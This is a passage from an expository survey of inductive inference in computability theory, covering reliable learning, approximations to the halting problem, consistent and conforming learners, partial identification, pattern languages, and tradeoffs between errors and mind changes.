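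The infinite sequence in this argument need not be computable. An operator for R-REL only has to work on recursive functions, so it may be undefined on that sequence, and the search for a common length may never end. Showing that R-REL contains more requires a class of yes-or-no functions whose operator must be undefined on some noncomputable sequence.

### Approximations to the halting problem

No algorithm can decide which programs halt when given their own number as input. An algorithm can approximate the answer by running program x on input x for a limited time, such as the running time Φₑ(x) of some program e. It outputs 1 if program x halts within Φₑ(x) steps, and 0 otherwise. A 1 is always right, but a 0 may be wrong because the program might halt later.

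Blum and Blum considered the class of all approximations whose waiting time is defined at every input x and never decreases as x grows. They proved that this class is reliably learnable on the recursive functions, but left open whether it is in NUM. Stephan and Zeugmann proved that it is not in NUM in *On the Uniform Learnability of Approximations to Non-Recursive Functions*. The class is therefore also not in T-REL, by the collapse for yes-or-no functions. Grabowski had already separated T-REL from R-REL with a harder proof.

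A learner can use an approximation's errors to bound its waiting time from above. Suppose that e waits x² steps on input x, and that program 20 halts on its own number after 5,000 steps. The approximation gives up after 400 steps and wrongly outputs 0 at 20. A learner that runs program 20 will eventually see it halt. It can then infer that the waiting time at 20 was less than 5,000 steps and, since waiting times never decrease as the input grows, that the same bound holds for every smaller input.

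Turning this into a time limit also requires dealing with functions that make no such errors. For each number x, let g(x) be the number of a program that ignores its input, runs program x on input x, then halts if the result is 0 and loops forever if it is anything else. Let H be the set of g(x) for which program x returns 1 on input x. An algorithm can list H, and all the programs in H run forever.

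No recursive function can equal 1 on every program that halts on its own number and 0 on every program in H. If A were such a function, a program d could return A(g(x)) on each input x. If d returns 1 on its own number, then g(d) is in H, so A(g(d)) should have been 0. If d returns 0 on its own number, then program g(d) halts, so A(g(d)) should have been 1. Correcting finitely many values of A would not help, because the corrected function would still be recursive.

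For a yes-or-no function f and an input x, one can therefore alternate between two searches:

- Look for a program y, with y at least x, that halts on its own number although f(y) = 0. If one appears, return the number of steps it took.
- Look for a program in H at which f has value 1. If one appears, return 0.

If f is recursive, one of these searches must end, or f with finitely many corrections would separate the halting programs from H. If f is an approximation in the class, the second search never ends, because an approximation has value 1 only at programs that halt. The first search then returns a number larger than the waiting time at x. Computing f(x) takes little more than measuring the waiting time and running program x for that long. With an allowance for this overhead, the search gives a time limit of the kind that R-REL requires. (For functions with other values, a third search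 can stop when one of those values appears.)

The same search shows that the class is not in NUM. Suppose that a computable list of functions contained the class. Applying the search to each function on the list gives a computable list of bounds, and some recursive function b is eventually at least as large as each of them. Choose a program e whose running time never decreases and exceeds b(x) at every x. Its approximation is on the list, so the bound for that approximation exceeds the running time of e at every input. From some input on, b is at least as large as this bound, so b also exceeds the running time of e, which contradicts the choice of e.

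The search may fail on total functions that are not recursive. For example, the function that gives the true answer for every program makes no errors and is 0 on all of H, so neither search ends.

### Waiting times that may decrease

The argument relies on the waiting times never decreasing. Without this condition, an error at program 20 still limits the waiting time at 20, but not the waiting time at 19. *Learning Classes of Approximations to Non-Recursive Functions* (Stephan and Zeugmann, 2002) studies the larger class in which the waiting times may go up and down. For a family of natural complexity measures, no learner can learn this class, even if the learner may keep switching among correct programs forever. For certain other measures that satisfy Blum's axioms, some learner learns it in the limit. The characterizations by time limits hold for every measure, but the definition of this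 class includes the measure, so whether the class can be learned can depend on the measure chosen.

Stephan and Zeugmann also replaced the halting problem with other sets whose members an algorithm can list. The resulting class of approximations, again with waiting times that never decrease, is always learnable in the limit. It may still have no learner that is reliable on the recursive functions. One case is a set with two properties:

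- The set is *hypersimple*. It leaves infinitely many numbers out, but for every computable way of assigning an interval to each starting point x, infinitely many of the intervals lie entirely inside the set.
- The set is not *high*. Even with free access to its membership answers, no algorithm can compute a function that eventually exceeds every recursive function.

Long runs of ones are common on a hypersimple set, and a learner cannot treat them as a sign that the target lies outside the class. This gives a second proof that LIM contains more than R-REL, without using functions that name their own programs.

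Such examples matter because self-describing functions can look like a coding trick. Janis Barzdin proposed a stricter test, now called *robust* learning, which requires a class to remain learnable after every suitable computable transformation of its functions. Stephan and Zeugmann found that the monotone approximations to the halting problem fail this test for natural cost measures but pass it for some artificial ones. They take this as evidence that the test excludes natural classes as well as coding tricks.

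### Finitely many candidates or infinitely many

Time limits explain how a reliable learner can drop a wrong program. Zeugmann also describes a characterization of R-REL that shows how the learner comes to change its mind forever. It uses a list of programs and a computable number d(i) for each entry i. An entry becomes a candidate for f if it returns the right values at all inputs from 0 to d(i). A class is in R-REL if and only if some such list and function d satisfy two conditions:

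1. Every function in the class has only finitely many candidates.
2. Whenever a recursive function has only finitely many candidates, one of them computes it.

Suppose the functions in the finite-support class are listed once each, and let d(i) be the position of the i-th function's last nonzero value, or 0 if there is none. The function 3, 0, 5, 0, 0, … then has two candidates, itself and 3, 0, 0, 0, …. The function that is 1 at the powers of ten and 0 elsewhere has infinitely many, because replacing everything after any one of its 1s with zeros gives a new candidate that agrees with it up to that point.

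The learner collects candidates as it finds them and combines them into one program. On each input, this program runs all the candidates in parallel and returns the first value that any of them produces. The learner removes candidates that return a wrong value. If there are finitely many candidates, the learner eventually finds them all, including a correct one. Those that remain either agree with the target or run forever, and the ones that run forever don't affect the output. If there are infinitely many candidates, the learner keeps adding new ones and never settles.

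### Fastest programs

Blum and Blum found a second characterization of R-REL, which compares the programs for a function with one another. Some functions have no fastest program. Manuel Blum's speedup theorem states that, for any computable standard of "much faster", there is a yes-or-no function for which every program has a much faster alternative on all but finitely many inputs. Functions in a reliably learnable class may also lack a strictly fastest program, but each has a program that is fastest to within a fixed computable allowance.

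Let O be a general recursive operator. Program i is an *O-compression index* of f if it computes f and, for every program j that also computes f and every input x,

Φᵢ(x) ≤ O(Φⱼ, max{i, j, x}).

Suppose that O squares the running time. If program j takes 1,000 steps on an input x at least as large as both i and j, then program i takes at most a million. Program i may be slow on some smaller inputs, but it takes at most the square of the number of steps that program j takes on the larger of i and j.

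Blum and Blum proved that a class is in R-REL if and only if there is a single general recursive operator O for which every function in the class has an O-compression index. Every recursive function has a compression index for some operator, because a class containing only that function is reliably learnable. This is consistent with the speedup theorem, which implies that for each general recursive operator O, some recursive function has no O-compression index. No single operator works for all recursive functions, because no learner can learn them all.

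The theorem guarantees that a nearly fastest program exists, but a learner may settle on a slower one. Blum and Blum left open whether a reliable learner can always find a compression index. Zeugmann showed that the algorithm they described does not always find one, but that a modified kind can be learned reliably. Whether T-REL has a similar characterization is still open.

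## Consistency with the data and how it limits learning

A reliable learner may hold a conjecture that contradicts data it has seen, as long as it eventually drops the conjecture. It seems natural to forbid this by requiring the learner to be consistent. A conjecture is *consistent* if its program returns the correct value at every input seen so far, and a consistent learner outputs only such conjectures. Akama and Zeugmann (2008), in *Consistent and Coherent Learning with δ-Delay*, compare a consistent learner to a student who can always repeat everything taught so far.

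A conjecture is inconsistent if its program returns a wrong value, or never halts, on an input whose correct value the learner has already seen. Wiehagen and Zeugmann (1994), in *Ignoring Data May be the Only Way to Learn Efficiently*, point out that this makes it worse than an ordinary wrong conjecture. Even so, some classes can be learned only by learners that output inconsistent conjectures.

Finding a program consistent with the data is easy, but converging while staying consistent is harder. After the data 3, 0, 5, a learner can output a program that returns these three values and zero everywhere else. To converge, however, it must keep one program while new values arrive, and to stay consistent, it must be sure that this program returns each new value. If the learner runs the program to check, it may wait forever for a result. If it switches to a program that certainly fits, it may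 abandon a correct program, and it may do so again at every later step. Gold's model does not require consistency, so a learner in that model can keep the program without checking it.

### Three versions of the requirement

The requirement depends on which data the learner must handle. The literature has three versions, each with its own collection of learnable classes:

- **CONS**, due to Barzdin: the learner must be consistent on data from functions in its class. On other data, it may output inconsistent conjectures or nothing at all.
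- **R-CONS**, due to Jantke and Beick: the learner must produce an output on all data, but its outputs need to be consistent only on data from its class.
- **T-CONS**, due to Wiehagen and Liepe: the learner must output a consistent conjecture on all data.

The R in R-CONS stands for a recursive learner, one that always gives an output, whereas the R in R-REL names the universe of recursive functions. The collections form a chain in which every inclusion is strict:

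T-CONS ⊂ R-CONS ⊂ CONS ⊂ LIM

Gold showed that requiring a learner in the limit to always give an output does not reduce what it can learn. The same requirement does reduce what a consistent learner can learn, because R-CONS is strictly included in CONS.

### A learnable class with no consistent learner

Barzdin and the Blums independently announced in the mid-1970s that some classes in LIM have no consistent learner, but neither paper contained a proof. Wiehagen published one in 1976. The proof uses the class of functions that have some value j ≥ 2 such that program j computes the whole function and every value after j is 0 or 1. An example is 5, 0, 812, 1, 0, 0, 1, …, provided that program 812 computes this entire sequence.

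A simple learner succeeds on this class by outputting the latest value that is at least 2, or 0 if there is none yet. On the example, it outputs 5, 5, 812, 812, 812, … and so converges to a correct program. But after the data 5, 0, it conjectures program 5, which may return 9 or never halt on input 1.

Now suppose that some learner S learns the class consistently.

1. Every finite sequence b is the beginning of some function in the class. By the fixed-point theorem, there is a number j ≥ 2 such that program j returns the values in b, then j, then zeros forever. So S must output a consistent conjecture on every finite sequence.
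2. Extend b once by a 0 and once by a 1. If S kept its conjecture in both cases, the same program would have to return both 0 and 1 on the same input. So S changes its conjecture in at least one of the two cases.
3. For any number j, build a function that starts with j. At each step, append a 0 if this makes S change its conjecture, and otherwise append a 1. By step 2, S changes its conjecture at every step.
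4. This construction is computable from j, so the fixed-point theorem gives some j ≥ 2 for which program j computes the function built from j. All its later values are 0 or 1, so it belongs to the class. But S never converges on it, which is a contradiction.

Balbach has checked this theorem in Isabelle as part of a longer chain:

FIN ⊂ CP ⊂ TOTAL ⊂ CONS ⊂ LIM ⊂ BC ⊂ all classes of recursive functions

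FIN stands for finite learning and BC for behaviorally correct learning. In CP, every conjecture must compute a member of the class. In TOTAL, every conjecture the learner makes on data from its class must compute a function defined at every input. The formalization proves that all six inclusions in the chain are strict. The chain does not include R-CONS, T-CONS or the reliable collections.

At each step, the simple learner from the proof uses only its previous conjecture and the new value. Such learners are called *iterative*. Any consistent learner can be made iterative, because running its conjectured program on the earlier inputs recovers all the data so far. But the class above can be learned iteratively and not consistently. Zeugmann and Zilles place iterative learning strictly between CONS and LIM in learning power.

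### Dropping a conjecture without testing it

A learner that doesn't check its conjectures against the data needs another way to discover that they are wrong. Wiehagen found one that works for every class in LIM. He proved that a class is learnable in the limit if and only if some list of programs meets two conditions. The list includes a program for every function in the class, and there is a computable function d such that any two programs i and j on the list behave differently on some input no larger than d(i, j). The difference may be that one program returns a value on that input while the other runs forever.

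Suppose the current conjecture is program i. The learner looks for another program j on the list that returns the correct value on every input up to d(i, j). If it finds one, program i must fail somewhere in that range, so the learner moves on to program i + 1. The learner never has to run program i, which matters because program i might run forever on some input and never produce a visible error.

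The learner never drops a correct program, because no other program on the list can agree with the data that far. It eventually drops every wrong program, because the target's own program is on the list and will pass the test. Until then, it may keep a conjecture that contradicts its data. Wiehagen and Zeugmann remark that learning seems to depend on knowing what to overlook.

### What separates the three versions

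The function built in the proof above starts with j, and program j computes it, so it is self-describing. Any learner that is consistent on all data therefore fails on some self-describing function, so the self-describing class is not in T-CONS. The class is in R-CONS, because the learner that repeats f(0) always gives an output and is consistent on every function in the class.

To separate R-CONS from CONS, Wiehagen and Zeugmann used the class of functions f for which exactly one of the programs f(0) and f(1) computes f. A consistent learner for this class runs both programs on all the inputs seen so far and outputs whichever first reproduces all the data. For any function in the class, one program always does. The wrong program fails at some input, and the learner never outputs it again after receiving the function's value there. On other data, both programs may run forever, in which case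 the learner outputs nothing.

No learner that always gives an output can learn this class consistently. Suppose that S is such a learner. A version of the fixed-point theorem due to Smullyan provides two programs, i and j, that can each use both numbers. Both programs return i on input 0 and j on input 1. Program i then continues as in the earlier proof, appending a 0 or a 1 according to which makes S change its conjecture, while program j waits. There are two cases:

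- Program i finds a suitable value at every step. It then computes a function on which S changes its mind forever. Program j never gets past its first two values, so exactly one of the two programs computes the function, which therefore belongs to the class.
- At some point, S keeps its conjecture whether a 0 or a 1 follows. Program i then continues with zeros forever, and program j copies the values so far and continues with ones. Both functions belong to the class, but S makes the same conjecture on both after the next value, so it is inconsistent on at least one of them.

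The construction has to run S on both possible continuations before establishing whether either begins a function in the class. This is possible only because S always gives an output.

The three versions can also be expressed as decision problems. A class is in T-CONS if and only if there is a list of programs that contains one for every member of the class, and an algorithm can decide whether any given program on the list reproduces any given data. For CONS, the algorithm needs to work only on data from the class. For R-CONS, it must always give an answer, but the answer needs to be right only on data from the class.

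Wiehagen showed that a consistent learner can learn every recursive function if it also receives an upper bound s on the smallest number of a program for the target. The learner starts with programs 0 to s. After each new value, it runs the remaining programs until, for every input seen so far, at least one has returned the correct value. If this takes t steps, it removes every program that has returned a wrong value within t steps. Its conjecture is a program that runs all the remaining ones in parallel and returns the first result. This result is correct on the known inputs, because a correct value arrives within t steps and any remaining program that gives a wrong value there needs more than t steps. The learner can remove programs only finitely often, so it converges.

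If s is too small, the search for correct values may never end, so this learner is not consistent on all data. For learners that are consistent on all data, the extra number s adds nothing, because each value of s gives an ordinary T-CONS learner, and an infinite computable list of T-CONS learners can be combined into one, as with reliable learners. In CONS and R-CONS, even two learners cannot always be combined, since the finite-support class and the self-describing class are both in R-CONS but their union is not in LIM.

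### Consistency and reliability

A learner that is consistent on all data is reliable on all total functions. If it repeats one program forever, that program must return the correct value on every input, since each value eventually becomes part of the data, so T-CONS is contained in T-REL.

A learner that is consistent only on its own class need not be reliable, as the learner for the self-describing class shows.

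Even consistency on all data does not help a user tell whether the current conjecture is correct. The finite-support learner is consistent on every function, but all its conjectures about the powers-of-ten function are wrong.

The connection with reliability becomes an equivalence if the data can arrive in any order. Blum and Blum proved that a class can be learned by a learner that is consistent on all data in any order if and only if the class is in P-REL, meaning that it can be learned reliably on all partial functions. They called this form of consistency the "overkill property".

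The time limits for P-REL make it possible to build a consistent learner. For these classes, the limit at input x has the form h(x, f(x)), so it depends on only one value of f. The learner can therefore check whether a candidate program returns each value seen so far within its limit. If it finds no suitable candidate, it outputs a program that returns the known values and zero elsewhere.

If the data arrive in the natural order, the time limit at x can also depend on the earlier values, which makes more classes learnable. In *Consistent Partial Identification*, Jain and Stephan (2009) give an example that combines the finite-support class with functions whose value at each even input 2n is large enough to bound the time needed to compute the value at 2n + 1. The value at 2n + 1 is at most n, but every program for the function takes a long time to compute it. A learner that receives the values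 in order already has the value at 2n when it must check the one at 2n + 1. In another order, the value at 2n + 1 may arrive first, and it is too small to give a useful time limit.

### Leaving out the latest data

Akama and Zeugmann weaken consistency by letting the learner ignore the last few values. A learner is consistent with delay δ if, after it receives f(0), …, f(n), its conjecture is correct on every input x with x + δ ≤ n. With a delay of 2, for example, a learner that has received ten values must reproduce the first eight. A delay of 0 gives ordinary consistency.

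A delay of 1 already helps. The class that separates T-REL from P-REL consists of self-describing functions f for which program f(0) takes at most f(x + 1) steps on each input x. Since the time limit for each input is the next value in the data, the learner can check program f(0) on every input except the latest. It keeps the program as long as the program passes these checks, and otherwise outputs a program for the data followed by zeros. This learner is consistent on all data with delay 1.

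No learner S that is consistent on all data without delay can learn this class. As in the proof that the class is not in P-REL, a program can choose each new value as T or T + 1, where T is the number of steps the program took on the previous input. Here it chooses a value that makes S change its conjecture. At least one of the two does, because S's conjecture must fit the new value and no program can return both values on the same input. Either choice keeps the function in the class, so S never converges on a function it should learn.

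For larger delays, Akama and Zeugmann let f(x + δ + 1) limit the running time on input x. If the learner must be consistent on all data, the resulting class is learnable with delay δ + 1 but not with delay δ, so each extra unit of delay makes more classes learnable. They obtain the same result for CONS and R-CONS by adding the finite-support class.

Every finite sequence is the start of some finite-support function, so a learner for the enlarged class must be consistent on all data, even under CONS, the weakest version of consistency. A suitable learner exists with delay 1, but none exists without delay, by the argument about T and T + 1.

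A learner that is consistent on all data with a fixed delay is still reliable. It may ignore a value for δ steps, but after that its conjecture must reproduce the value. The enlarged class for delay 1 therefore has a learner that is reliable on all total functions, although it has no consistent learner. Conversely, the self-describing class is in R-CONS but has no reliable learner on the recursive functions. So neither R-CONS nor R-REL contains the other.

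No fixed delay δ is enough to learn every class in T-REL. Minicozzi's union theorem provides a reliable learner for the union of the classes for all values of δ, but a learner with a fixed delay would fail on the part that needs a longer one. For functions that take only the values 0 and 1, allowing a delay makes no more classes learnable, because all these collections then contain only classes in NUM.

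Delay also does not remove the difference between consistency on one class and consistency on all data. The self-describing class is in R-CONS without any delay, but no learner that is consistent on all data with a fixed delay can learn it, since such a learner would be reliable. *Dynamically Delayed Postdictive Completeness and Consistency in Learning* extends the idea to delays that the learner computes while learning, which may differ between data points.

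Akama and Zeugmann also considered a weaker requirement, which does not change what can be learned. A *coherent* learner must be correct on the latest value but may get earlier ones wrong. It can be made consistent by replacing its current conjecture with a program that returns the known values up to the step at which the learner last changed its conjecture, and follows the current conjecture afterward. The learner has kept this conjecture since that step, so the conjecture was correct on each new value as it arrived, and the modified program reproduces all the data. The same method works with delays and for all three versions of consistency.

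### Conjectures that may be undefined on known data

Of the two ways to be inconsistent, returning a wrong value is the one that a user can detect. Wiehagen defined a weaker requirement, *conformity*, that forbids only this. On each known input, the program must return the correct value or never halt. The collection of classes learnable in this way, CONF, lies strictly between the other two:

CONS ⊂ CONF ⊂ LIM

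CONF is smaller than LIM, which may be surprising because the difficulty with consistency comes from programs that may not halt. The proof uses the same class that showed CONS is smaller than LIM. Suppose that S is a conforming learner for this class. As before, every finite sequence begins a function in the class, so S must be conforming on all data. We can then build a function by appending a 0 if this makes S change its conjecture, and a 1 otherwise.

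A third case is now possible, in which S keeps its conjecture whether the value at the new input is 0 or 1. The conjectured program is not allowed to contradict either value, so it must run forever on that input. The function has a value there, so the conjecture is wrong. If S converges on the function, this third case must hold from some point on, so S's final program is wrong. By the fixed-point theorem, some function built this way belongs to the class.

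A learner can learn some classes only if it sometimes conjectures programs that return wrong values on inputs whose correct values it has already seen. Zeugmann and Zilles consider this result of great interest for the philosophy of science. Allowing programs that do not halt on such inputs helps only when the learner need not conform to data from functions outside the class. Akama and Zeugmann report that Fulk showed that learners that must be conforming on all data can learn exactly the classes in T-CONS.

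### Returning to one program infinitely often

All the learners so far must eventually settle on one program. Osherson, Stob and Weinstein introduced a weaker standard, *partial identification*. The learner may keep changing its conjecture forever, but it must output one correct program infinitely often and every other program only finitely often.

If it need not be consistent with the data, a single learner can partially identify all recursive functions. It uses a list that contains every function computed by some program exactly once. Whenever it finds that an entry agrees with the target on one more input, counting up from the first, it outputs that entry again. The target's entry keeps passing this test, while every other entry passes only finitely many times because it returns a wrong value or runs forever on some input. When no entry has newly passed the test, the learner outputs a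 program it has never output before.

Jain and Stephan required partial identification to be consistent with the data. No consistent learner can partially identify all recursive functions, and which classes such a learner can partially identify depends on the order of the data. If the data arrive in the natural order and the learner must be consistent on all data, consistent partial identification and learning in the limit each cover classes that the other does not.

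The self-describing class shows one direction. Suppose that M is a learner that is consistent on all data. By the fixed-point theorem, some program e returns e on input 0 and, on each input x + 1, searches for and returns a value y, larger than the previous one, for which M outputs a program number greater than x. Such a value exists because M must output a different program for each possible y, and only finitely many programs have numbers up to x. The program numbers that M outputs on this function therefore grow without bound, so M outputs each program only finitely many times.

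For the other direction, Jain and Stephan build functions much as in the proof of Barzdin's union theorem, with stretches of zeros that end in a nonzero value whenever the learner predicts another zero. The nonzero value also encodes how long the search for that prediction took. They combine these functions with the finite-support class. As in Barzdin's theorem, no learner can learn the combined class, even in the behaviorally correct sense.

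A consistent learner can partially identify the combined class because it needs a time limit only at infinitely many moments. Each nonzero value gives a time limit for all the inputs up to that point. During a run of zeros, the learner may have to output other consistent programs, but it can return to the correct one at the next nonzero value. Ordinary reliable learning, by contrast, requires time limits that hold at all but finitely many inputs.

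This advantage disappears if the data can arrive in any order. A learner that must be consistent on all data can then partially identify only the classes it could also learn by settling on one program. By the theorem of Blum and Blum, these are the classes in P-REL. Jain and Stephan left open whether the same equality holds for CONS and R-CONS.

### Ignoring data to save time

The results above rely on the fact that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is consistent with the data. Wiehagen and Zeugmann asked whether inconsistent conjectures can also help when an algorithm can always check consistency. They found an example in *pattern languages*, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1980.

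A pattern is a string of letters and variables, such as ax₁x₂b. It generates every string made by replacing each variable with a nonempty string of letters, using the same replacement wherever a variable repeats. For example, ax₁x₂b generates aabbb but not aabba. The learner receives strings, each labeled as belonging to the language or not, and must converge to a pattern that generates the language.

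A consistent learner can go through all patterns and choose the first that fits the data, but this can take a very long time. Angluin showed that deciding whether a pattern generates a given string is NP-complete. The class P contains the decision problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. If any NP-complete problem is in P, then P equals NP.

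Wiehagen and Zeugmann proved that, if P ≠ NP, no consistent learner for pattern languages can compute each conjecture in polynomial time. A learner that did so could quickly find a pattern that generates every string in one finite set and none in another, whenever such a pattern exists. Given the first set labeled as in the language and the second as out, it would have to conjecture a separating pattern to be consistent. But finding such a pattern is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for doing it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, so the result remains conditional.

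A learner that is allowed to be inconsistent with the data can work in polynomial time, without any assumption. Lange and Wiehagen found one in 1991 that uses only the shortest strings seen so far. In the shortest strings of a language, a single letter replaces each variable. A position where the letter never changes across these strings therefore holds a letter of the pattern, and positions that always change together hold the same variable.

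Suppose that the target is ax₁x₂b and that the learner has received aabbb, aaab and abbb, all labeled as belonging to the language. The learner ignores aabbb because it is longer than the others. In both remaining strings, the second and third letters are the same, so the learner conjectures ax₁x₁b. This pattern generates only strings of even length, so it is inconsistent with aabbb. When aabb arrives, its second and third letters differ, and the learner corrects its conjecture to ax₁x₂b without ever having had to test whether a pattern generates a string.

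A trivial way to make any learner fast at each step is to run it for a limited time and repeat its latest finished conjecture. Wiehagen and Zeugmann point out that this has no real advantage, since the total time until the learner succeeds does not fall. Lange and Wiehagen's method avoids the hard computation altogether.

The advantage of ignoring data depends on the order in which the data arrive. If the strings come in order of length, and alphabetically within each length, Lange and Wiehagen's learner is both fast and consistent. The advantage also depends on how hard it is to check consistency. If an algorithm can test membership in polynomial time, any polynomial-time learner can be made consistent and still run in polynomial time. Wiehagen and Zeugmann conjecture, however, that inconsistent learners can still be much faster in some of these cases.

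They also conjecture that their theorem holds if the learner receives only strings that belong to the language. Their proof does not cover this case, because a learner could then output the pattern x₁ for a while. This pattern generates every nonempty string, so it is consistent with any such data and takes no time to find.

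## Reliable learners with tolerated errors, few mind changes or chance

No learner can learn the self-describing class reliably on the recursive functions, although an ordinary learner can learn it with no mind changes. Perhaps reliability is less restrictive under a looser standard of success, such as one that allows the final program to be wrong on a few inputs.

### Final programs with errors

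A program can be wrong at an input by returning a wrong value or by failing to halt. Ambainis, in *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, calls these errors of commission and errors of omission. A learner learns a class with at most *a* errors if, on every function in the class, it converges to a program that is wrong at no more than *a* inputs. If the learner is reliable, its final program has at most *a* errors whenever it converges on a function in the universe.

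Let T-RELᵃ be the collection of classes that have such a learner for the universe of all total functions, and let T-REL* allow any finite number of errors. Kinber and Zeugmann (1985), in *Inductive Inference of Almost Everywhere Correct Programs by Reliably Working Strategies*, showed that each additional error makes more classes learnable:

T-REL ⊂ T-REL¹ ⊂ T-REL² ⊂ … ⊂ T-REL*

The same holds for R-REL, where the universe is the set of recursive functions. Case and colleagues strengthened the result by showing that, for every n, some class is reliably learnable on all total functions with n + 1 errors, but no learner, reliable or not, can learn it with n errors.

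For n = 0, a construction with one gap shows why. By Gold's conversion, an algorithm can list learners L₀, L₁, L₂, … that always give an output and together learn everything that any learner can. For each i, build a function that starts with the value i and then proceeds in stages:

1. Let b be the values chosen so far. Leave the next input k open and put zeros at the inputs after it, one at a time.
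2. Meanwhile, run the program that Lᵢ conjectured after b on input k. Also give Lᵢ the data b followed by more and more zeros, including a zero at k.
3. If the program halts on k, fill the gap with a different value. If Lᵢ changes its conjecture first, fill the gap with 0. Then start a new stage after the last zero.

If every stage ends, the function has a value everywhere, and Lᵢ either changes its mind forever or settles on a program that is wrong on infinitely many inputs. If some stage never ends, we fill its gap with 0. Lᵢ then keeps a program that never halts on k, so it fails again.

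The class consists of all recursive functions that result from these constructions, where a gap that stays open may take any value. A learner that may make one error reads i from f(0) and conjectures a program for the i-th construction. It keeps running this program, and if a result contradicts the data, the learner changes its conjecture at every later step. If no result contradicts the data, the program is undefined on at most one input. The learner is therefore reliable on all total functions when one error is allowed. With n + 1 open inputs in each stage, every learner that may make n errors fails by the same argument.

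Tolerating errors does not, however, make up for the learning power lost by requiring reliability. Minicozzi's theorem on finite changes still holds when learners may make errors, so a reliable learner for the self-describing class could be turned into one for all recursive functions. No learner can learn all recursive functions, even if each final program may have finitely many errors. So LIM and R-REL¹ each contain classes that the other lacks.

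The choice of universe still matters when finitely many errors are allowed. Case and colleagues started with a class of yes-or-no functions that is in R-REL but not in T-REL, and repeated each value of each function at infinitely many inputs. Finitely many errors leave almost all the copies correct, so an error-tolerant learner for the new class could be turned into an exact learner for the old one. The new class is therefore in R-REL but not even in T-REL*.

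### Programs that keep changing

Behaviorally correct learning lets a learner switch among correct programs forever. Kinber and Zeugmann showed that a learner with this freedom can correct any finite number of errors in a program. After each new value, the learner corrects its program at all the inputs it has seen. If the program is wrong only at inputs 3 and 1,000,000, every conjecture is correct once the value at 1,000,000 has arrived. The learner still outputs a new program each time, because its list of corrections keeps growing. It sends an error message only when the underlying program changes, so it remains reliable.

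Requiring reliability on the recursive functions no longer limits what can be learned if the learner may both keep switching programs and make finitely many errors in each. Leo Harrington found a learner that succeeds on every recursive function in this sense and is therefore reliable on them.

After seeing n values, Harrington's learner conjectures a program that works roughly as follows. On input y, the program looks for the first of the programs 0 to n − 1 that reproduces all n values within about y steps per value, and returns that program's result on y. If none qualifies, it allows more time. Once n is large enough, those values rule out every wrong program before the first correct one. On large inputs y, that correct program has enough time to pass the test, so the conjecture is wrong on only finitely many inputs.

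The number of errors may grow as more data arrive, and the errors may fall on the next value the user needs. Case and colleagues cite a theorem by Podnieks that a class is learnable in the behaviorally correct sense, without errors, if and only if a single algorithm, for every member, predicts the next value correctly from some point on. No algorithm does this for all recursive functions. The conjectures of Harrington's learner must therefore give a wrong next value infinitely often on some recursive function.

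Kinber and Zeugmann conclude that, even under this standard, no learner that is reliable on all total functions can learn every recursive function, or even the self-describing class. Take such a learner, and let b be any finite sequence of data. Some total function that starts with b is so far from computable that every program is wrong about it infinitely often. The learner must send infinitely many error messages on this function, so some finite continuation of b makes it send one. An algorithm can search for such a continuation, append it, and repeat. The result is a recursive function on which the learner sends error messages forever.

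### Extra mind changes

Reliability can also force a learner to change its mind more often on functions it does learn. One example is the class that contains the function that is always 1 and all staircase functions that climb from 1 to 5 in steps of one and then stay at 5. A staircase may stay at each lower value for any finite number of inputs, as in 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, ….

An ordinary learner needs only one mind change. It conjectures the constant function 1 until a 5 arrives, and then conjectures the data seen so far followed by 5s forever. On 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, …, which is outside the class, it conjectures the constant function 1 forever.

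A learner that is reliable on the recursive functions cannot do this. We can give it 1s until it conjectures the constant function 1, and then give it 2s. It must eventually change its mind, because its conjecture would be wrong if the 2s continued forever. Once it conjectures that they do, we move on to 3s, and then do the same with 4s and 5s. If it never settles while receiving one of the lower values, we keep giving it that value until it has made four mind changes and then climb to 5. In every case, the learner makes at least four mind changes on a staircase in the class. Four are enough for a learner that always expects the latest value to continue forever.

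Case and colleagues use staircases that end at n + 2. An ordinary learner still needs one mind change, but no reliable learner can learn them with n mind changes, even if its final program is allowed finitely many errors. The extra mind changes occur because every finite initial part of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, … also begins a staircase in the class, so the learner cannot rule out either function and must allow for both.

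For the class of functions with finite support, the difference in mind changes between ordinary and reliable learners is unbounded. If finitely many errors are acceptable, an ordinary learner can conjecture the zero function and never change its mind. If a reliable learner made at most n mind changes on this class, it would make at most n on any function, because every finite sequence begins a function with finite support. It would then converge on every recursive function and, being reliable, learn them all with finitely many errors, which is impossible.

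Some classes require no extra mind changes. One is the time-limited class that separates T-REL from P-REL, where f(x + 1) limits the running time of program f(0) on input x. A reliable learner can output f(0) until the program exceeds a time limit or returns a wrong value, and change its conjecture at every step after that. On functions in the class, the program does neither, so the learner never changes its mind.

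### Conjectures that data can refute

Popperian learners, which conjecture only programs that halt on every input, never make errors of omission. The Popperian learner that always conjectures the zero function is unreliable, but it becomes the reliable learner for the finite-support class if it is modified to correct the errors that the data reveal.

Case and colleagues prove that the method works in general. The new learner runs the old one's latest program on more and more inputs and adds a correction whenever it finds a wrong value. If the new learner converges, it eventually keeps one program with a fixed list of corrections. That program halts on every input, so the learner would have found any other wrong value, and the corrected program is right everywhere.

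The proof needs only that, on each function in the universe, the old learner's conjectures from some point on halt on all inputs. This weaker condition covers more classes. A suitable learner for the time-limited class above outputs f(0) while the checks succeed and, once one fails, outputs the zero function forever. No Popperian learner can learn this class, because Popperian learners can learn only classes in NUM, and this one is not even in P-REL.

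Reliable learning thus covers classes that Popperian learners cannot learn. It is less clear whether it covers more than the weaker condition does. It does not when there is a fixed limit on mind changes and no errors are allowed, because a reliable learner can switch permanently to the zero function once it exceeds the limit. If it never exceeds the limit, it converges to a correct program, which halts everywhere. Case and colleagues left the question open for learners without such a limit. If the final program may have finitely many errors, some classes can be learned reliably on all total functions with no mind changes, but not by any learner that satisfies the weaker condition on all total functions.

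Popperian learners can also trade errors for mind changes. Suppose that one of them needs at most n mind changes if its final program may have m errors. Another can then reduce the errors to m′ with at most

(n + 1) · (1 + ⌊m / (m′ + 1)⌋) − 1

mind changes, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, suppose that a learner never changes its mind but may be left with five errors. To allow only one, the new learner corrects the program after it finds two errors and again after it finds four, which takes two mind changes. To allow none, it needs five. Case and colleagues show that, for some classes, no learner of any kind can do better than the formula.

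For the class built with gaps, even an unlimited number of mind changes cannot replace the tolerated error, because the learner makes errors of omission. Its program never returns a value at an open input, so the learner has no wrong value to detect there.
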